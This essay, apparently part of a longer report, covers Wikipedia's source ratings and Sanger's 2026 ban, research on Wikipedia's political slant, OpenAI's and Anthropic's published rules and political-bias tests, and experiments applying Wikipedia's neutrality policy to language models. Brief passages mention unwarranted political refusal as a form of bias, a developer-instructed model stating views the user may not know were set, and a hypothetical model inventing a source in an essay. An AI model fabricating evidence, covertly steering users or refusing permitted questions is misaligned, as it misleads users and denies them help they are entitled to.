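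Forty-three Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation's board to overturn the decision. The Foundation answered that it does not intervene in how volunteers classify sources. The ADL therefore had no higher body to appeal to, though editors can reopen the question if the facts change. The closers had said that more editorial review and named authors on the entries would help the database's case.

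### Sanger's argument

In his manifesto *Nine Theses*, Sanger calls Wikipedia's perennial sources list a one-sided blacklist. He thinks it helps entrench a single outlook, which he labels "globalist", academic, secular and progressive.

Sanger's argument is better than the labels attached to it. If editors choose which sources count as reliable partly out of political sympathy, every article can match its sources and still be politically slanted, and a reader who checks each footnote will find nothing wrong. Editors can't rely on the rating process to catch the problem, because participants judge an outlet largely by what publications already considered reliable report about it.

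The pool of editors who rate sources may also narrow if those who lose disputes leave. Sverrir Steinsson, a political scientist, described in 2023 how Wikipedia grew firmer against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories while editors more sympathetic to them, or to conservatism, became discontented and left. His paper was not an attack on Wikipedia, which its title calls "the Last Good Place on the Internet".

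I would not treat the circularity as fatal, because nobody can judge a witness without relying on some other witness.

The fault becomes serious if documented errors can't change a rating in either direction. The list doesn't divide neatly by politics. Editors rate The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph generally reliable, and they have deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. National Review is in the middle category with Jezebel and Salon. But a list can include left-wing and right-wing outlets in every category and still favor one side overall. A proper test would have fact-checkers score articles without knowing which outlet published them, then compare each outlet's error rate with its rating.

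Sanger's other main charge is that the people who hold power on Wikipedia are mostly anonymous. He looked at the arbitrators, the "bureaucrats" (who can grant administrator rights) and the "CheckUsers" (who can inspect technical data to catch people running several accounts). By his count, only 14.5 per cent of them give a full real name. He argues that a platform more influential than most newspapers should name its leaders, as newspapers do, so that people can hold them to account.

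### What Sanger would change

Sanger's boldest proposal is to let Wikipedia host competing articles on the same subject, each written within a declared framework and aiming for neutrality within it. This would end the fight over a single opening sentence, but opponents would no longer be pressed to address each other's evidence. In the Brannock example, one article could give 212 deaths and another 400, and no editor would have to explain the difference.

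Sanger would also let editors cite the outlets they now exclude, with a note on how different groups regard them. Under his proposal, articles could not take sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates academia. That rule would protect minority views that turn out to be right, but it also seems to stop articles from stating evolution as fact if enough people object on religious grounds.

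On governance, Sanger wants an elected editorial legislature, public ratings of articles, and an end to most indefinite blocks. He would also identify the most powerful users by name and have the Foundation pay to protect and indemnify them. The money might help with lawsuits, but it is less clear that it would deter harassment. Naming these users would also miss many of the people who decide source ratings, because an editor can take part in a rating, or close one, without holding any of the offices he lists.

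### The ban of June 2026

After returning to the site, Sanger proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a WikiProject being a group of editors who coordinate work on a subject or problem. Sanger told Bandler (*Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, 2026) that one of its aims was to prevent bias against "currently disfavoured views and groups", including Jewish and pro-Israel views.

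While editors were debating whether to approve the project, Sanger shared a link to the debate with his 91,000 followers on X. "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," he wrote, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. An administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, told 404 Media that they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

Editors took the matter to an administrators' noticeboard, and on 22 June the closer found a "clear consensus" for a community ban. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) reports that participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed off the site and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Many also worried that his actions amounted to calls for outing (exposing editors' real identities). Some preferred a narrower restriction, but those proposals did not win consensus.

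Sanger denies canvassing. He called the proceedings a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges, no designated prosecutor and no separation between prosecutor and judge. The procedure did go wrong in one respect. Such discussions should stay open for 72 hours, but an administrator imposed the ban before then. Another administrator reinstated it about ten hours later, after the 72 hours had passed.

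Sanger's post was mildly worded, but it went to an audience he had spent years telling that Wikipedia was biased. Editors had already punished both sides of the Gaza dispute for recruiting outsiders, so the rule was not invented for him. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* adds that the draft project was not itself a bannable offence. His complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, because the same people made the accusations and judged them, and "significant concern" about outing is weaker than a finding that he had called for it. None of this shows whether the source ratings are slanted.

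### Measuring the slant

David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic wrote the best-known recent study, which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published in 2024. Rozado collected 1,628 terms with political associations, mostly names of politicians, journalists and organisations, in 12 groups. He found the paragraphs in English Wikipedia that mention them and gave a random sample to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The model labelled each mention as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1), and labelled its emotion.

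A senator whose mentions are 30 per cent positive, 50 per cent neutral and 20 per cent negative has an average of +0.10 on this scale. If one in five of the neutral mentions were negative instead, the average would be zero.

Rozado found more negative sentiment, anger and disgust around right-leaning terms, and more joy around left-leaning ones. He called the bias "mild to moderate" and found no such gap for British MPs. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the lowest average sentiment and Scott Morrison had one of the two highest, though both led Australia for the same centre-right party.

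In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a review for The Signpost with the same title as the study, Bayer takes the results seriously but raises several objections. Rozado apparently didn't check the model's labels against human judgements. In the published data, the model labelled a mention of the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, as positive when the text just stated who ran it, and as negative when the text reported that a union had clashed with it. Most of the groups studied are American, so Rozado may be holding an international encyclopedia to one country's idea of the political centre.

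Bayer mainly objects to Rozado's baseline, which assumes that an unbiased encyclopedia would show equal sentiment towards left and right. NPOV instead requires fidelity to reliable sources, so if those sources cover one party's politicians more harshly, a faithful article will too. This is a fair answer to Rozado, but not to Sanger, who says that editors have filtered the sources.

Older research measured vocabulary instead of sentiment. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu searched 28,000 articles on US politics for phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other, such as "death tax" (Republican) and "estate tax" (Democratic). Early articles leaned Democratic on average. The lean shrank over the following decade, mainly because newer articles leaned the other way, while most articles kept roughly the slant they started with. This measure has a baseline problem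 too, because it counts "estate tax" as Democratic wording even though it is the tax's legal name.

In 2018 the same two researchers compared Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica on matching political topics. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. Because Wikipedia's articles are longer, the gap almost disappeared when measured per word. Heavy editing seems to reduce bias, though many articles never receive it.

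Who does the editing may also matter. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi et al., 2019) inferred editors' politics from whether they worked more on liberal or conservative articles. Balanced teams of committed partisans produced better articles than like-minded teams, and had longer, more substantive arguments on the talk pages. The study measured quality rather than neutrality, but its result supports Sanger's wish for more conservative editors, provided they come to work on articles.

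The study closest to Sanger's charge is Yang and Colavizza's *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, a 2024 journal article. Using a dataset of nearly 30 million citations, they found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that editors cite. The lean remained after they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability. This suggests that accuracy alone doesn't explain the lean, although the reliability scores came from another rating organisation, whose judgements are open to the same doubts.

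A newer figure is much weaker evidence. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026) reports the ADL's finding that 91 per cent of one banned editor's changes were still in place. We can't tell whether that is high without the survival rate for comparable editors who were never banned, and the surviving changes may include many routine fixes, such as corrected dates.

The studies make it fairly likely that Wikipedia's coverage of American politics leans modestly left of centre, but they don't show that the source ratings caused this. Greenstein and Zhu found the lean in Wikipedia's earliest years, long before the perennial sources list existed. The list could still preserve or increase the lean, and researchers could test this by measuring the slant of articles before and after editors deprecate a source those articles rely on.

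### Source policies in chat assistants

A company that runs a chat assistant makes the same kind of judgement, even if nobody writes it down. Its staff choose which websites to filter out of the training data and choose or configure the search system that ranks pages during retrieval. Leaving every website in is also a choice, and it favours whoever publishes most.

Suppose a provider shared the editors' doubts about the ADL and quietly ranked its pages lower for questions about Israel. "Black box" would be an accurate description in that case, because the ADL might notice fewer visitors but would not learn which subjects the change covered, what evidence prompted it or how to reverse it.

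Providers have a reason to keep such choices private. Forty-three organisations could protest within days of the ADL decision because the closers had stated clearly what they decided, and a company that published its own ratings could expect similar letters, some from lawyers. Wikipedia's editors put up with such protests, and their ratings may still be wrong. But Sanger can point to the entry he objects to and read the argument behind it, even while banned.

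## OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules and bias tests

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep most of their decisions about sources private. Both publish long documents on how their models should behave, including on divisive questions. OpenAI first released its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the current version replaced a much shorter one in January 2026. Each company has also built a test for political bias and published scores.

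### The rules for disputed questions

The main rule in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is headed "Assume an objective point of view". Models should "fairly describe significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Nearly all of this resembles Wikipedia's NPOV policy, and OpenAI's stated aim of minimising editorial bias is worded much like that policy's central sentence.

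"Level of acceptance" differs from Wikipedia's due weight, which ignores public opinion. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, so a belief held by half a country but few specialists could get a lot of space or very little. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of the 2024 version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to letting popularity decide how much attention a view receives.

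OpenAI tells its models to follow the evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should give the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. In one of its examples, the model should clearly answer no to "Is genocide justified?"

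Wikipedia's Gaza editors argued over whether a war was a genocide, which is a question of fact, law and definition. A model has to put that question into one of OpenAI's categories before it can apply the rule, and the category largely determines the answer. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists, but gives no test for when an opposing perspective is valid. NPOV has no test for "seriously contested" either, but Wikipedia's editors settle each case in public, while ChatGPT decides again in each conversation.

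OpenAI's sample answers show a much looser standard of attribution than Wikipedia's. Its approved reply to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" mentions "some proponents" who care about fairness and "opponents" who fear lower investment, but it names no economist, party or study. If an editor wrote that in a Wikipedia article, another would probably ask who these people are. OpenAI's rule does mention citations, but only "when appropriate".

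OpenAI also wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each position. That is more generous than NPOV, under which editors report only the arguments that a side has published. An editor who thinks of a better argument must leave it out as original research.

Objectivity is only a default. Users can override it, and so can developers who build products on OpenAI's models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it replies "No". OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the developer's instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change the default, because objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift". OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose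 in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Wikipedia's editors cannot suspend NPOV for an article, even if they all agree to.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent" and "harm minimization" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples will be least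 useful for contested claims.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", a principle it attributes to the constitution. The January text of *Claude's constitution* calls for balanced information on contested questions and describes itself as the "final authority" with which all other guidance should agree.

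Claude's system prompt contains more specific instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms (Fortune, 2025). Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position well enough that people who hold it would take the description for their own.

Equal depth is a sensible standard for disputes about values, because research can't show that one side of the euthanasia debate deserves 70 per cent of an answer. But political arguments also contain many factual claims, and under NPOV a claim supported by forty studies would get more space than a rival claim supported by two. Anthropic could reply that equal rigour leads to unequal conclusions when the evidence is unequal. That seems right, though the model would still have to determine how much of a question is factual.

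Neither company has added anything like Wikipedia's perennial sources list to these rules. OpenAI's rules refer to "reliable sources" without defining the term, giving an example of a rating or providing a noticeboard where a publisher could dispute one.

### Changing the rules

OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec online, so anyone can compare their wording. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI released the February 2025 version under a CC0 licence, which lets people copy and adapt it without permission. It put the source files on GitHub, where programmers share files and track changes to them. It also ran a pilot that collected feedback from about 1,000 people. OpenAI said it would not write a blog post about every update.

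OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* has short notes on four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The August update "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". This matters a good deal for contested claims, because a question such as "Why did the company hide 188 deaths at Brannock?" presupposes that the historian was right. The note describes the change in one clause, without giving a reason, and also mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits".

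Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The company says many changes came from public feedback, which it gathers from forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

Suppose somebody wants to replace "level of acceptance" with "support among specialists". A Wikipedia editor could make a change like that directly on the policy page, and the proposal and objections would stay on record even if it failed. An outsider can submit the suggestion to OpenAI, but if the phrase doesn't change, they won't learn whether anyone considered it.

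OpenAI's method has some advantages over Wikipedia's. A campaign cannot change the result by recruiting five sympathisers, and a dated summary is easier to follow than a revision history with thousands of entries. Wikipedia's editors can also change a policy without most readers noticing, as they did when they reworded the opening of the verifiability policy.

Changing a rule also has a less direct effect at OpenAI than at Wikipedia. When Wikipedia's editors amend NPOV, other editors can read the new wording and follow it that day. OpenAI has to train a model to follow new wording. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects from its models within about three months, and OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully comply. Training may lag behind the text, teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to cover an unusual case. A user who gets a slanted answer can point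 to the rule it breaks, but can't tell which of these problems caused it.

Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it published its document for a similar reason, so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour and send useful feedback. It uses the constitution in training and wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says it writes chiefly for people. Anthropic is less forthcoming about amendments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz accepts that it is too early to make the text hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

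In January 2025, OpenAI deleted a phrase from a policy paper on the American AI industry and explained why after journalists noticed and asked. The earlier draft had said that models should aim to be politically unbiased by default. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, a company spokesperson said that objectivity was still a core principle. The paper was separate from the Model Spec, and the deletion may well have been the routine tidying that OpenAI said it was. Wikipedia gives editors a box beside the save button to explain each change, although plenty of them leave it empty.

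### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. The questions on each topic range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization".

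A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer on five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation* is dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation* is repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- *Personal political expression* is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage* is favouring one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one.
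- *Political refusal* is declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard and to check the grader's scores, and even these scored above zero.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. When a model was biased, it most often expressed an opinion, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's anger. Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did.

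That last result is hard to interpret because the charged questions differ in more than their political slant. The liberal border question is about funding and dying children, while the conservative one is about why the country doesn't use its military. If OpenAI's staff happened to make the liberal questions more provocative, the models would seem more susceptible to liberals.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 per cent of the political responses could be biased under this estimate. At a billion responses a day, up to 100,000 could be biased.

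### Anthropic's test

Anthropic published its test a month later, in November 2025. It compares the two answers a model gives to each of 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts, which cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, analysis and jokes. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. Anthropic calls the first measure even-handedness and uses it as the headline score.

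Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay for requiring voters to show photo identification, and another asks for an essay against it. The first user gets four paragraphs, with an argument about public confidence and figures from other countries. The second gets a statement that voter identification is a complex issue on which people disagree, followed by two general sentences about access to the polls. Either reply might look acceptable alone, and the second even sounds neutral, but comparing them shows that only the first user got the essay they asked for. The pair should fail on even-handedness, though the second reply would do better than the first at acknowledging opposing views.

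Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 97 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports scores of 95 per cent for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66 per cent. If every pair counts equally, Gemini failed about 40 pairs and Llama about 460.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences this small mean little, since a score of 95 per cent on 1,350 independent pairs has a margin of sampling error of about 1.2 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because each topic has nine pairs on average, and a model that handles one pair badly may well mishandle the others on that topic.

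### Objections to the scores

Both companies use their own models as graders, and a grader that shares the tested model's habits may not flag them as bias. To check for this, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade replies to a subsample of 250 prompts, as described in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one reply sounded neutral but never did what the user had asked, much like the second reply about voter identification. In others, one side got noticeably better arguments and evidence.

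Claude's verdict seems the better one in these cases, but Llama's score depends partly on how strict the grader is. Anthropic also could not set the two graders to exactly the same strictness, because the software could read the probability that Claude assigned to each verdict and apply a cut-off, whereas GPT-5 supplied only the verdict. Crude favouritism seems unlikely, since a Claude grader ranked a Google model first, but two models trained on similar text could still fail to detect the same slant.

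Outsiders can investigate this further because Anthropic released its prompts, grading instructions and method, according to AI News' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*. A sceptic could replace the grader with a panel of Democrats and Republicans. OpenAI published sample questions and simplified grading instructions, which help explain its test but aren't enough to repeat it. Anthropic is also working with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review that covers political conversations.

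A deeper problem is that a model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. Suppose one user asks Claude to argue that 212 people died at Brannock and another asks it to argue for 400. If both essays are equally long, fluent and well organised, the pair should pass. It could pass even if the model had invented a parish register for the second essay, because the grader compares the essays with each other and doesn't look anything up. A model that wrote a shorter case for the figure with less evidence might fail, although Wikipedia's due weight rule would require an article to give that figure less space. A model could also write excellent essays for both parties and still favour one of them whenever a user made it choose.

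OpenAI's test partly avoids this because it penalises unequal coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". The grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, using reference answers that OpenAI's staff wrote as a guide. Anthropic has said that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

Both tests also focus heavily on the US. Anthropic acknowledged that its test concentrated on US politics. OpenAI says it began with US English, and that early results suggest the main axes of bias are "consistent across regions". That claim is about the form bias takes, such as volunteering opinions or omitting a side, and doesn't show that ChatGPT is as balanced on Kashmir as on gun control. A grader trained to detect a lean towards Democrats or Republicans may miss words that give offence in Delhi or Islamabad.

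Finally, the prompts are single questions, whereas a user in a real conversation may spend an hour pushing in one direction. OpenAI's sample of real traffic partly addresses this. Anthropic has conceded the limitation, but it can test longer exchanges. In April it reported that it had used simulated conversations of several turns to check whether Claude would help run covert influence campaigns, and judged that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time.

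Live answers also depend on retrieval, which OpenAI left out of its bias test because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a large omission because models can search the web for most of their answers. When Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent. A model can summarise both sides of its search results fairly and still mislead the user if the search engine ranked one side's pages first. Leaving out retrieval is like checking a Wikipedia article for loaded words without checking how editors had rated its sources.

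### The US government's neutrality rules

Both companies published their tests soon after the US government began to demand political neutrality from its suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

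The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells one model to everybody has a reason to train it for the strictest large customer. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay to remove the model. Companies can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, which gives documents like the Model Spec and tests like Anthropic's commercial value.

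The Decoder concluded that Anthropic was adapting Claude to political demands in the United States. Its evidence was a line in Anthropic's training guidance about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". This evidence is weak because the same sentence also included more progressive viewpoints. Fortune also connected Anthropic's work to the campaign against "woke AI", and quoted a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company and the administration wanted the same thing.

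The order can't fully explain the companies' rules and tests, because OpenAI's rule on objectivity dates from 2024 and the company described its test as the result of months of work. The political pressure probably affected when the companies published and what they emphasised, but it is harder to show that it changed their models' answers.

The order would make a poor Wikipedia policy. Its only example of dogma comes from one side of American politics, and it lets a government judge whether a supplier has been neutral, even on questions about that government. Wikipedia gives officials no special say in how an article describes a dispute that involves them.

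It does, however, set a penalty for breaking the rules, which neither company's own document does. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office also told agencies to get suppliers to provide a way for staff to report answers that violate the two principles. This channel is for people who use the model in a federal job, while people using ChatGPT at home can click thumbs-down on an answer.

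## Experiments that give language models Wikipedia's neutrality policy

OpenAI's rule on objectivity resembles NPOV, but several research teams have given models Wikipedia's policy itself. They tested whether a model with the policy in its prompt would judge and write text as an experienced editor does. NPOV suits this test because it is short and public, and two decades of edits show how people apply it.

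### Spotting a biased sentence

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label each of 300 sentences biased or neutral. The sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had compiled from edits made between 2004 and 2019. The corpus pairs each sentence that an editor changed for breaking Wikipedia's neutrality policy with the editor's new version. Half of the 300 sentences were from before such edits and half were from after. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

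The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mistral's Mistral-Medium. One prompt gave no definition of neutrality. Another listed five rules from the policy, such as "Avoid stating opinions as facts". A third included only the rules about language and described the kinds of loaded wording in the corpus. The team tried each prompt with and without ten examples of editors' decisions.

Across all these combinations, the models were right 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did best, scoring 63 per cent when given the five rules and no examples, but the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any model. The 64 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from a later test in which GPT-4 also got examples with worked reasoning. The team scored that test on only 90 sentences, so the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points.

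The models failed in different ways. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83 per cent of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call them neutral. All three seemed to rely on conspicuous words. GPT-4 flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement "called Obama a hypocrite", although the sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement, as NPOV requires. The models tended to miss sentences like one stating that a bill "protects Americans against discrimination". That sentence has no loaded adjective, but "protects" arguably assumes that the bill works.

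The test was hard, and its labels were imperfect. Each label reflects one editor's judgment on one day, and the models received each sentence without the rest of the article. An editor may also have fixed one fault and left another, so a model that flagged the second fault would be marked wrong. Crowdworkers in an earlier study also struggled with a similar task, correctly identifying the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence 37 per cent of the time.

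### Rewriting it

GPT-4 did better when the team gave it sentences that editors had already found biased and asked it to fix them. It rewrote 200 sentences in four ways. In two of them it first wrote a critique, and in two the team told it to change as few words as possible. On average, it removed 79 per cent of the words the Wikipedia editor had removed (recall), but the editor had removed only 37 per cent of the words it removed (precision).

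For example, one article stated that a language was "unfortunately" rarely used by residents of Java, "especially because they think out of date". The Wikipedia editor removed only "unfortunately" and did not fix the grammar. One of GPT-4's versions also dropped "unfortunately", and ended with "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". Not counting small words such as "they", which the study ignored, GPT-4 removed "unfortunately", "especially" and "think". These included the one word the editor removed, so GPT-4's recall was 100 per cent. Only one of its three removals matched the editor's, so its precision was 33 per cent.

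GPT-4's version reads better but makes a weaker claim. The original gave the residents' opinion as the main reason for the decline, and GPT-4, which had no source to consult, changed it to a possible reason. Another of its versions dropped the opinion and attributed the decline to "changes in linguistic preferences", which sounds neutral but explains almost nothing. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, someone would have to check either version against the citation.

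There would be a lot to check, because GPT-4 changed about 14 words per sentence, counting additions and removals, while editors changed about four. GPT-4 added more words than it removed, and editors did the opposite. When the prompt without a critique told GPT-4 to change as little as possible, precision rose from 37 to 47 per cent, but recall fell from 77 to 67 per cent. Two members of the team also read 48 rewrites closely and found no invented facts, but they did find needless hedges and needless references to a second side.

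Readers still preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those by editors. In a blind comparison of paired rewrites, 147 Americans chose GPT-4's as more neutral 70 per cent of the time and as more fluent 61 per cent of the time. But they saw single sentences, with no article or sources, and may have mistaken good grammar for neutrality, so their choices are better evidence of what sounds neutral to the public than of what is neutral.

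Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model-written text often broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy by being too positive or promotional, and that they revised it heavily before using it. English Wikipedia has since banned contributors from adding such text without reviewing it. Bayer and Bri report in The Signpost's research column, *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, that cleaning up model-written text was a key frustration in the discussion that led to the ban. They also suggest that editors may change little in each other's sentences partly out of courtesy, which a precision score can't measure.

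### Tests of newer models

Bayer and Bri call GPT-3.5 "by now rather dated", and GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the 64 per cent figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer tests have measured somewhat different things, but two are relevant to the same question.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four models to rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. Each politician had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated only 25 per cent neutral. If both rated the full set, they must have disagreed on at least 61.9 per cent of it. The study had no human ratings to compare these with, so it doesn't show which model was closer to an editor's view.

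The team also removed the definition and repeated the ratings on a sample of 200 articles. The models gave exactly the same rating as before 86 per cent of the time. Vlahos and colleagues take this as reassurance that the definition hadn't favoured Wikipedia, but it also suggests that the definition did little to guide the models. The models may already have learned NPOV from Wikipedia in training, though if so, DeepSeek and Claude learned very different versions of it.

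*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, systems that search the web repeatedly and then write a report. The agents wrote articles on 100 subjects for which Wikipedia had a recent "Good Article", one that had passed a volunteer review. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each agent's article with Wikipedia's on 39 criteria taken from Wikipedia's guidelines. On the neutrality criteria, an agent built on GPT-5 beat the Wikipedia article 54 per cent of the time. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro won 46 per cent, and no other agent reached 28 per cent.

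The GPT-5 agent's articles contained only 21 per cent of the facts in the Wikipedia articles they were compared with, and the highest figure for any agent was 31 per cent. An article can score well for neutrality while leaving out most of what Wikipedia's editors thought worth including. The missing facts don't prove that the articles were unbalanced, because a short article can be proportionate, and many of the subjects, such as parasitic ants, were hardly controversial.

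### Google's answers to controversial questions

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to act as Wikipedia editors, while two teams at Google tried to make a chat assistant answer controversial questions in the spirit of NPOV.

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), Chang, Tomanek and colleagues took arguments from the website ProCon instead of letting the model choose them. Britannica's staff list arguments there for and against 72 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. The team's system gave one, two or three arguments from each side to a version of LaMDA, a Google language model, which turned them into a readable answer. The team had tuned the model on just 80 examples.

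The researchers then built a checker to detect hallucinations, where the answer contains an argument that wasn't on the list, and coverage errors, where it omits one that was. To get enough faulty examples for training, they altered the lists behind sound answers. Removing an argument from the list turned that argument in the answer into a hallucination, and adding one created a coverage error.

Given one sound answer and one with a genuine hallucination, the checker would rate the faulty one as more suspect 95.3 per cent of the time. For coverage errors, the figure was 90.5 per cent. It did worse on subtler distortions, at about 85 per cent for hallucinations and 76 per cent for omissions. These distortions included changing "consensus" to "unanimity", which badly overstates how much support a view has.

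The checker compares an answer with the list, so it can't detect an argument that ProCon's staff left out. The system always used the same number of arguments from each side. An answer with two arguments for and two against would pass even if nearly every specialist agreed with one side. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't settle when a model should write "many experts" and when "a few experts", and that choosing wrongly could elevate fringe arguments.

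Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, to write balanced answers without a list. Four writers prepared 300 questions and answers on 89 topics, making some answers deliberately one-sided, and annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality. The team used the scores to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how an annotator would score any answer. They then adjusted PaLM 2 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

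They tested it with 1,190 new questions, about a quarter of them on topics absent from the training set. Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral, and similar automatic raters looked for supporting detail and oversimplification. The table gives results for four versions of PaLM 2. All but the first had the central sentence of Wikipedia's policy in the prompt.

| Version of PaLM 2 | Rated neutral | Contains supporting detail | Avoids oversimplification |
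|---|---|---|---|
| No policy sentence | 41% | 56% | 66% |
| Policy sentence only | 80% | 35% | 42% |
| Policy sentence, plus training on good examples | 97% | 60% | 69% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 99% | 85% | 91% |

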